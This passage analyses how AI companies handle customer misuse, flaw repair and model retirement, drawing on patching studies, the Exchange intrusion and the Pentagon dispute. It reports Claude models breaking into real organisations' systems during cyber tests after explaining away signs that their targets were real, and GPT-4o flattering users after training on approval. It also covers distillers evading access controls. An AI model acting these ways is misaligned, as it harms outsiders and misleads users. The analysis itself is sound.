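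Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the most detailed of the recent reports, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so they cannot be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

The reports show that a ban often fails to keep an abuser out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't sell. The operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

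### Who loses when a customer misuses a model

Some abusers cost the seller money. Someone who pays with a stolen card, for example, uses computing that the card's owner will refuse to pay for. In one of Anthropic's cases, data thieves used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Even a seller that cared nothing about the retailer would want to stop this, because the company that owned the key would dispute the bill.

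Distillation, or training a rival model on the seller's outputs, threatens the seller's future sales. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and giving much larger numbers for some of them.

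| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, relied on resellers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot showed customers the answers as if they had come from Kimi.

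Other American developers report similar attempts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. TechInformed reported that Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to expose Gemini's reasoning. Google (2026) says that private companies worldwide make such attempts.

Sellers have much less business reason to stop customers from defrauding outsiders. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as the people users thought they were meeting. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these fake personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The victims paid for the messages, and neither they nor most of Anthropic's other customers would have known that Claude was involved.

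Anthropic banned both Alibaba's accounts and the dating-app studio, but a rough calculation shows that the rule R + L > C + S applies very differently to the two cases. Suppose every exchange earned Anthropic two cents after costs. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be worth about $3 million, so banning its accounts would make commercial sense if a copied model threatened more than that in later sales, which is a small amount for a company of Anthropic's size. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages for the dating apps in those two weeks, which would be worth about $47,000. Banning the studio would protect hardly any of Anthropic's other revenue, so only liability or bad publicity (L) could justify that ban commercially.

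Anthropic reports that it has built classifiers to detect distillation, traces groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, and makes Claude summarise its reasoning so that transcripts are less useful for training. Since Fable 5.1, it has also stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The dating apps met less resistance. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled, even in some where a user mentioned a serious illness, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play.

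This fits the view that a seller works hardest to protect itself, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic doesn't publish what it spends on preventing each kind of misuse. Its strict biology safeguards also count against that view, because they mostly protect outsiders and cost it sales.

Work against one kind of misuse often helps against another. Most of the dating studio's accounts came from Chinese reseller networks, which Anthropic already tries to find because distillers use them. Safeguards that protect outsiders can also protect the seller. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

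Safeguards can also lead a customer who is misusing a model to switch to a cheaper one from the same seller. A researcher working on a dangerous form of bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic eventually banned the researcher and judged that the weaker models had mostly helped with clerical tasks.

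Most of the customers in these cases had already broken another rule by using a false identity, a stolen key or a reseller, so banning them doesn't show whether a seller would give up a large, properly identified company whose ordinary business harms other people. Anthropic's report does cover commercial spyware vendors, which are real businesses, but it doesn't include a figure for the revenue the company lost by banning them.

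### Grok's paywall

Grok is an AI model made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X in January 2026. X users could ask Grok in a public reply to edit a photograph. Around the start of 2026, many of them used this to create sexualised images of real people, mostly women and sometimes children.

On 9 January 2026, X began letting only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's replies. People who hadn't paid could still make images in Grok's separate app and on its website. A spokesman for Britain's prime minister objected that X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.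 The block applied to everyone, including subscribers, and X kept the paywall in place.

X argued that limiting the tool to subscribers would make it easier to hold abusers accountable. The argument has some merit, because police can usually identify the bank customer behind a payment card, and a paying user has more to lose from a ban. Payment records can also connect seemingly unrelated accounts. In its first DeepSeek investigation, Anthropic noticed that many of the accounts shared payment methods.

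A determined abuser can get around a payment check. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators used virtual cards and disposable email addresses for a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts. Resellers use stolen cards. The check works better against a man who pays with his own card to make a humiliating picture of a colleague. Even then, the company learns who he is only after he has made the picture, and knowing his identity helps the colleague only if somebody acts on it.

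A company can check its users' identities without charging them. Anthropic sometimes requires identity checks when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country where it doesn't sell. A paywall identifies users less reliably, and it gives the company income from the feature that was misused.

That income makes it more expensive to refuse requests. Refusing a free Grok user costs X no subscription revenue, but once only subscribers can use the tool, every refusal may annoy a paying customer. If 20,000 people paid $8 a month mainly for unrestricted image editing, blocking it could cost X up to $160,000 a month. X still imposed the block five days after the paywall. The most likely explanation is that regulators had made L far larger than any such sum, since on 9 January the company had shown little sign of wanting to go further.

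### Customers that Anthropic gave up

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China. It had previously allowed their foreign subsidiaries to buy. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Amodei later put the loss at several hundred million dollars.

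Anthropic put the revenue it lost by turning away customers at $250 million, which would have been about 5% of its annualised revenue, recently announced to have passed $5 billion. Few AI companies have given a figure that large for customers they turned away, but outsiders can't check how much Anthropic's would have spent.

The rule also applies according to who owns a customer, regardless of how the customer uses the model, so a Chinese-owned furniture shop in Singapore loses access along with a military contractor. Anthropic justifies the policy on national security grounds, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks". The policy also makes it harder for some of Anthropic's strongest competitors to copy its models, which gave the company a commercial reason to accept part of the loss.

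Some of the excluded customers came back through resellers. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges took place between eight and eleven months after the rule began. Anthropic had therefore given up open sales to the excluded customers it could identify, while some hidden sales continued. That probably made the remaining users harder to monitor, but without the rule the distillers could have worked more cheaply and on a larger scale.

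### What one large buyer can demand

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, but the two later disagreed over permitted uses. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

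Amodei explained the refusal in a public statement in February 2026, arguing that current AI models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a human and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. The Department held that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Neither side accused the other of already misusing Claude in these ways, so the dispute was about who gets to define misuse.

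In March, the Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricted the military's own use of Claude and stopped defence contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but chose a rarely used security law.

Government lawyers told an appeals court in May that the military couldn't rely on a company that might "pull the plug" because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the same time, the administration was trying to work out how to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats.

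This buyer saw a host's ability to withdraw its model as a defect in the product, though supporters of hosting count it as a safeguard. A hospital or a power company might have a similar worry, but it couldn't respond by restricting Anthropic's sales to other companies.

Two courts reached opposite results because the Department had made two designations under different laws. According to a court brief from Anthropic, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally blocked one of them on 26 March. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she ruled against it permanently on 27 August, calling it "unlawful retaliation". Lin accepted that the military has wide latitude to choose its suppliers, according to CNN coverage quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). On that reasoning, the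 Department may stop buying from a company that refuses its terms, but may not punish the company for its views.

In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the Department's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

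Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the ruling would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it up. By 11 September, the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

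Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A loss of $2 billion would be ten times the value of the $200 million contract. An ordinary customer can threaten to withdraw its own business, but a government can also frighten or restrict a supplier's other customers. Anthropic still refused to drop its two restrictions. Its refusal is strong evidence that a seller will sometimes keep a rule at great expense, but weak evidence about how sellers treat large private customers, who have less power and usually attract less publicity. Public attention may also have helped Anthropic with other buyers, but nobody has published an estimate of that gain.

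OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department at the end of February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes, a term Anthropic had refused to accept without its two exceptions. It also prohibited using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term in early March prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

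The two companies were worried about the same uses, but OpenAI tied its limit on weapons to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even where the law allowed the use. If the Department's policy stopped requiring human control of a certain weapon, the wording of OpenAI's limit might no longer cover it. OpenAI argued that its other protections made up for this. The model would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would keep control of its safety filters, and staff with security clearance would stay involved.

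Those protections depend on OpenAI's willingness to use them against a customer that had just shown what it could do to a supplier. The Department also had other possible suppliers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close relationships between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. When several companies compete for the work and one refuses, the military may be able to get the same capabilities from another.

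## How quickly sellers repair flaws

Repairing a flaw mostly takes engineers' time, whereas banning a customer means losing that customer's money. The speed of repair therefore depends less on the sales forgone (S in the rule R + L > C + S) than on the cost of the work and what the seller loses by waiting. Researchers have measured how fast software vendors patch flaws, and their findings help to interpret the few well-documented cases in AI.

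### Publicity and patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that public disclosure of a flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The data came from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws.

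The 137% is the increase in the chance that a vendor who hasn't yet patched a flaw will patch it on a given day. In the 2010 journal version, the same researchers wrote that disclosure multiplied this chance by nearly two and a half. The two versions agree, since a 137% increase makes the chance 2.37 times as large.

A daily chance of 2% would roughly fit both estimates. A vendor with that chance takes 50 days on average. Disclosure raises the chance to 4.74% and cuts the average wait to 21 days, which saves 29 days. (This treats the chance as constant, which it probably isn't.)

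Publication also helps attackers. In this example, users are exposed for 50 days if the flaw stays secret and for 21 days if somebody publishes it. If publication makes attacks more than 2.4 times as frequent, users will suffer more attacks before the patch arrives, even though it arrives sooner. As a compromise, CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days' notice before publishing a flaw.

The estimate doesn't come from an experiment. People who find flaws may publish them because a vendor has ignored their reports, in which case the true effect of disclosure is larger than the estimate. They may also publish when they know a patch is nearly ready, in which case the true effect is smaller.

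Vendors also patched flaws faster when the flaws were severe or CERT/CC had handled them. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that vendors valued its analysis.

Open-source vendors patched faster than vendors that kept their code secret. This fits poorly with the theory that sellers repair their products to protect their income, because anyone can copy open-source software without paying. But outsiders can also read open-source code, find the faulty line and propose a correction. Nobody can do that with an AI model's weights, so the result is weak evidence that developers of open-weight models will repair them quickly.

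### Phones that customers buy once

A patch protects users only once it reaches their devices. *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) tracked 20,400 Android phones and tablets whose owners had installed a research app. It checked each device's Android version against a list of 11 critical flaws that affected every maker's devices. On average, 87.7% of the devices were exposed to at least one of these flaws between July 2011 and July 2015. A typical device received 1.26 updates a year.

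The 87.7% figure excludes devices that had received an update that might have contained the fix. It also measures exposure, and an exposed phone may never be attacked.

Most phone makers earn their money when they sell the phone. Buyers often pay in instalments over 12 to 24 months, but usually to a network operator. If a one-off payment were enough to explain neglect, all makers should have neglected their phones to a similar degree. They didn't. Thomas and colleagues gave each a score out of ten:

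score = 4f + 3u + 6/(1 + e^m)

Here f is the share of a maker's devices free of known critical flaws, u is the share running the maker's newest version of Android, and m is the average number of known flaws that the maker had not fixed on any device. Nexus phones, which Google sold under its own brand, had an f of 0.39, a u of 0.48 and an m of 0.56. The three terms are 1.56, 1.44 and 2.18, which add up to 5.18, and the published score is 5.17 because of rounding.

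| Devices | Free of known critical flaws | On the maker's newest version | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Nexus | 39% | 48% | 5.17 |
| LG | 22% | 33% | 3.97 |
| Samsung | 13% | 4% | 2.75 |
| HTC | 14% | 10% | 2.63 |
| Symphony | 0% | 8% | 0.30 |
| Walton | 0% | 9% | 0.27 |

Google writes Android, and it sent updates directly to Nexus phones. Other makers first had to adapt each update to their own phones, and network operators could then test it and ask for changes. The delay seems to have come mainly from the makers. A new version took 350 days to reach half of all Android devices. Once it appeared on any phone of a given model, though, it reached half the phones of that model within 30 days, so owners evidently installed updates when they got them.

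Thomas and colleagues compare the phone market to Akerlof's market for used cars, because the maker knows whether a phone will get updates and the buyer doesn't. They published their scores partly to help buyers choose.

Buyers of Windows XP fared much better after a one-off sale. Customers who paid once for it in October 2001 could get security updates from Microsoft every month until April 2014. Microsoft wrote the updates itself and could send them directly to users, without going through a phone maker. It also had future versions of Windows to sell, so a bad reputation would have cost it money.

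The 87.7% figure is too old to describe today's phones. Google began publishing monthly security bulletins in August 2015 and later redesigned Android so it could update some parts directly. Google and Samsung now promise seven years of updates for their leading phones, and European Union rules that took effect in June 2025 aim to keep free updates available for at least five years after a model goes off sale. Customers still pay once for a phone, so a change in the revenue model can't explain these improvements.

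### A hosted service with paying subscribers

Microsoft failed to keep Exchange Online, its hosted email service, secure even though organisations pay for it by subscription, which should give Microsoft a continuing reason to maintain it. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

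The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage and didn't prioritize automatic replacement. Other large cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, although they sold their services in much the same way.

The wish to keep subscribers may have worked against security in this case, because an outage annoys every paying customer at once, while an old key does no visible harm until somebody steals it. The Board doesn't make that argument.

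The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 and 16 June, using an alert it had built on a log of who opened which mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence, called G5, which the State Department had bought but the Commerce Department hadn't. Microsoft switched on the log for Commerce after the attack, but the log recorded only new activity, so Commerce couldn't fully work out what the intruders had taken. British victims lacked the log too, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble checking what Microsoft told it.

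The State Department's log also protected the other 21 organisations. Selling logs as an extra is a poor idea because one customer's log can benefit others in this way. If the more expensive plan cost each of the 22 organisations $1 million, and early discovery of an attack saved each of them $200,000, none would buy the plan for that reason alone, although a single purchase would save the group $4.4 million. The Board recommended that cloud companies include security logs in their basic service. Microsoft had charged for such logs until shortly before the recommendation.

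AI sellers also charge for logs. Anthropic lists audit logs among the features of its Enterprise plan, so a small firm on a cheaper plan might struggle as much as the Commerce Department did to reconstruct what an intruder had done.

Microsoft repaired the service much more promptly than it had maintained it. The State Department contacted the company on 16 June, and ten days later Microsoft realised that the intruders were using its own key. By 3 July it had revoked the key, corrected the flaw that made the key so powerful and replaced other keys, none of which required customers to install anything.

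Customers can't inspect a hosted service, so they depend on the host to explain failures honestly. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely account of how the thieves had obtained the key. It soon learned that it had no evidence for a central part of that account, but didn't publish a correction until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

### How hosting concentrates risk

Exchange Online was an attractive target because one stolen key opened mailboxes at many organisations. August, Niculescu and Shin (2014) modelled this problem mathematically in *Cloud Implications on Software Network Structure and Security Risks*. A vendor can sell a program that customers install themselves, a hosted version, or both. The installed version mainly attracts undirected attacks, such as worms that spread between unpatched computers, while the hosted version mainly attracts directed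 attacks on the vendor's systems.

In the model, customers who install the program can protect themselves by paying to patch it, or they can leave it unpatched. Each one who doesn't patch increases the danger for the others. Hosted customers don't patch anything, but their risk rises as more people use the hosted version.

Offering both versions can reduce losses by dividing customers between them. In an example that isn't from the paper, 100 customers run an unpatched program, and each loses $1 for every customer who runs the same version. Each loses $100, for a total of $10,000. If half of them move to a hosted version with the same rate of loss, everyone loses $50 and the total falls to $5,000.

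The hosted version can also increase losses. If patching is cheap and all 100 customers do it, attacks cost them nothing in this example. If 40 of them then switch to the hosted version, each loses $40, and the average loss across all 100 rises from zero to $16. August and colleagues find that in markets where attacks are very costly, the hosted version reduces average losses if patching is expensive but can increase them if patching is cheap. Where attacks do little damage, it always reduces average losses.

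The vendor's spending on security also depends on how much damage attacks do. Where they do little damage, the vendor spends more on both versions as the risk grows. Where they do great damage, it tends to spend more on the installed version and less on the hosted one. It may spend less on protecting hosted customers because it can also limit the danger to them by raising the price to keep their number small.

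Like *Patching the Cloud*, the result raises doubt about whether hosts are diligent. But neither model compares token fees with subscriptions, and the losses in the model by August and colleagues fall on the software's users, not on third parties.

An AI developer may not get the benefit of having two versions, because that benefit rests on the assumption that each version has its own flaws. When Moonshot hosts a model and also releases its weights, both versions contain the same trained model, so a flaw in the weights affects users of both. Only Moonshot's own customers are sure to get the correction.

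### The flattering update to GPT-4o

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. The late-April update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

After a model's basic training, OpenAI has it answer many prompts, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

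User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no test for flattery. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, feedback from users and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sam Altman announced on 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model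 update after complaints about tone* (2025). A company that put revenue first would have restored it to paying users first, but the gap of a few hours may have had a purely technical cause.

A seller that wants subscribers to renew has reason to train its model for users' approval. That incentive also made the repair urgent for OpenAI once users complained about the flattery. The link to revenue was indirect, because OpenAI wasn't paid for each thumbs-up and free users could give one too. If the flattery had been a little subtler, more users might have enjoyed it, and OpenAI would have had fewer complaints to act on.

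OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement, since people may tire of flattery, but it still relies on users to notice what is bad for them. OpenAI later addressed that weakness better by adding tests for flattery to its launch process and committing to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

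### Claude's unauthorised access to outside systems

Unlike GPT-4o's flattery, which users could see, the flaw that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 had drawn no complaints from outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a sealed environment, but an outside testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

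No customer was using the models at the time, and the models ran without the filters that Anthropic adds for customers. The people harmed were strangers, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic hadn't noticed the three incidents either, although the earliest dated from April. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs. It had found the three incidents by the following day. The office of US Rep. Casar argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

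The company then accepted some expensive delays. It stopped outside testing of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also paused some of the riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported that it had resumed outside testing with new safeguards by 31 August. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. If each costs Anthropic $500,000 a year, that is over $6 million a month, not including the value of the features they would otherwise have built.

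Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models themselves. Anthropic tightened its monitoring, strengthened the environments where it trains and tests models, and set conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without filters.

Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed. Before disclosing it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the disclosure on 10 September. Anthropic also gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks.

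Anthropic changed its diagnosis after investigating further. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models kept stating that their targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It took about six weeks to publish this correction, while Microsoft took six months to publish its own.

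A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair. Disconnecting the test environment from the internet fixes an operational mistake, but a reckless model needs further training. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has some evidence that additional alignment training helped, but it found no single cause of the behaviour, and the repair is still far from complete.

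Arora and colleagues could count a flaw as patched on the day a vendor released the patch. A company fixing an AI model often has to estimate how much rarer the bad behaviour has become, which takes many tests when the behaviour is already rare. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The tester also has to think of a situation that would trigger the behaviour. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed real clues with simulated ones.

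### What safety filters cost to run

Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Such filters let a host protect people before it repairs the model, but they use computing power every time the model answers.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026, the company described a new design in which a check that uses little computing screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more. The added computing fell to about 1%, and the filters refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The Fable filters cover more subjects, so they may need more computing.

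For a job that brings in $2.40 and costs the seller $1.20 in computing, the older filters would add 28 cents to that cost and reduce the profit by 24%. The newer ones would add about a cent and reduce it by 1%. Engineering has therefore done more to make this safeguard affordable than switching fee types could have.

How a seller charges affects who pays for a safety filter. A seller that charges per token can add the cost to its price, so heavy users pay most of it. A seller that charges a subscription has to absorb the cost or raise the fee for everyone. A customer that runs the model's weights on its own computers would have to pay to run the filter and could save that money by leaving it off.

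### How companies respond to a warning

Nobody appears to have compiled a record of AI flaws with the date of each report and repair, like the one Arora and colleagues used. The cases that companies have described in detail allow only a rough comparison, and companies may be more willing to describe their faster repairs.

| Flaw | Who or what prompted the response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Exchange Online, 2023 | A paying customer | Repaired within 17 days of the report |
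| Flattery in GPT-4o, 2025 | Users, and OpenAI's own monitoring | New instructions 3 days after the release began, old version restored after 5 |
| False alarms in Fable 5's biology filter, 2026 | Anthropic knew of the problem at launch | Improved after about 2 months |
| Break-ins by Claude models, 2026 | A competitor's disclosure | Tests stopped after 2 days, several weeks of further work |

Repair time depends heavily on the kind of repair. OpenAI had an older version of GPT-4o ready to restore, whereas Anthropic had to make its biology filter more accurate without letting dangerous requests through. That Anthropic took two months is therefore not evidence that it cared less about its customers than OpenAI did.

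Companies can give less weight to internal warnings than to external ones. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release, but the company acted only after the public had used the update. Microsoft had known for years that it needed to replace its old keys.

A report of a flaw in an AI model may also need to reach several companies. If a researcher finds a flaw in Kimi K3, Moonshot can correct its own service, but Together AI and DeepInfra also need to know. CERT/CC coordinates such reports for ordinary software. Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded more slowly without its involvement, which suggests that AI would benefit from a similar coordinator.

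### Payment, hosting and disclosure

Disclosure has the best evidence. Arora and colleagues measured its effect across many vendors, and the Claude incidents fit the pattern. After a competitor published a similar failure, Anthropic found in a day what it had missed for three months. Disclosure works whether a flaw hurts customers or strangers, because it raises L, the liability and loss of reputation that a seller faces for doing nothing.

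Hosting mostly affects how quickly a finished repair reaches users. Microsoft and OpenAI each corrected a service for all its users within days of understanding the problem, while a new version of Android took almost a year to reach half the devices in the Cambridge study. But hosting didn't make Microsoft look for the flaw, and it made the flaw more dangerous by putting so many customers behind one key.

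How customers pay affects repair speed less than the arguments for and against each revenue model suggest. Windows XP and the worst Android phones were both one-off sales, and Exchange Online had subscribers when Microsoft neglected its keys. These cases differ in more than how customers pay, so they could easily hide a moderate effect. Payment did influence which flaws came to light. Microsoft charged extra for the log that revealed the Exchange Online intrusion, and OpenAI trusted its users' approval when its own testers had doubts.

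## Whether sellers withdraw versions that customers still pay for

Retiring a flawed model takes it away from every customer, including those the flaw never affected, while a repair usually leaves them with the product they chose. This makes retiring a popular model commercially harder than monitoring or repairing it. AI companies still retire models often. Anthropic ended access to eight Claude models on its own API between January and November 2026. But companies mostly do this to free the processors that old models occupy, and that motive is weakest when a dangerous model has many customers.

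### Who wants to keep an old version

Businesses like fixed versions of a model because they can keep using what they have tested. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims has adjusted its instructions until the answers came out right, and a more capable model may answer differently. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer feared that retiring an image model would spoil the look of a game. Another asked the company to keep two speech models because "familiar voices matter".

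The seller has to keep an old model's weights loaded on processors to answer requests promptly, even when few arrive. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces customers to switch models and interrupts research. A seller must also support, test and monitor every extra model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. Retiring harmless old versions can improve safety a little, because the same staff have fewer models to watch.

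Suppose an old version earns $3 million a year. Its successor can serve the same customers with fewer processors, and the seller can earn $1.5 million from the freed processors. If a fifth of the customers leave rather than switch, the seller loses $600,000 but is still $900,000 ahead. If 500 customers each spend $10,000 testing the successor, they spend $5 million in total, but the seller can ignore that cost unless they leave. Sellers may therefore retire old models earlier than is good for their customers. If a flawed version earning the same amount has no successor, withdrawing it costs the seller the whole $3 million, so the seller may withdraw it too late to protect people who aren't customers.

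A seller's financial reason to keep an old version depends on how customers pay. A seller that charges per token earns less from an old version as its use declines, so it has less and less reason to keep the version available. Subscribers pay the same fee whichever model they choose, so an old version brings in nothing extra unless removing it would make people cancel. A large customer can reserve processors and pay for them whether or not it uses them. OpenAI may sell such dedicated capacity to developers who want a model after its shutdown date. A seller paid this way has little financial reason to withdraw the version.

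### Windows and the price of late patches

Microsoft planned to end support for Windows 98 in January 2004, but extended it to June 2006 after customers protested. Ending support meant that Microsoft would stop fixing the program, though it would still run on people's computers.

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025 and offered businesses extended security updates at $61 per computer for the first year, with the price doubling in each of the next two. All three years would cost a business $427 per computer. Consumers could get the first year for $30, or for free if they backed up their settings to Microsoft's cloud.

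Charging gives a seller a reason to keep repairing a product it would rather abandon. If a year of patches for an old system costs $50 million to write, charging $61 each for a million computers would cover it. The rising price also pushes customers towards the newer system. But extra copies of a finished patch cost Microsoft almost nothing, and every computer whose owner doesn't pay stays vulnerable to intruders, who can use it to attack others. In May 2017, as the WannaCry worm spread, Microsoft gave all Windows XP users a patch normally reserved for customers with paid support contracts.

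Charging for extended support may also tempt a seller to end free support early, because customers who can't move quickly will pay the most for it. Competition limits this, since a customer who feels trapped may choose another supplier next time.

### GPT-4o, channel by channel

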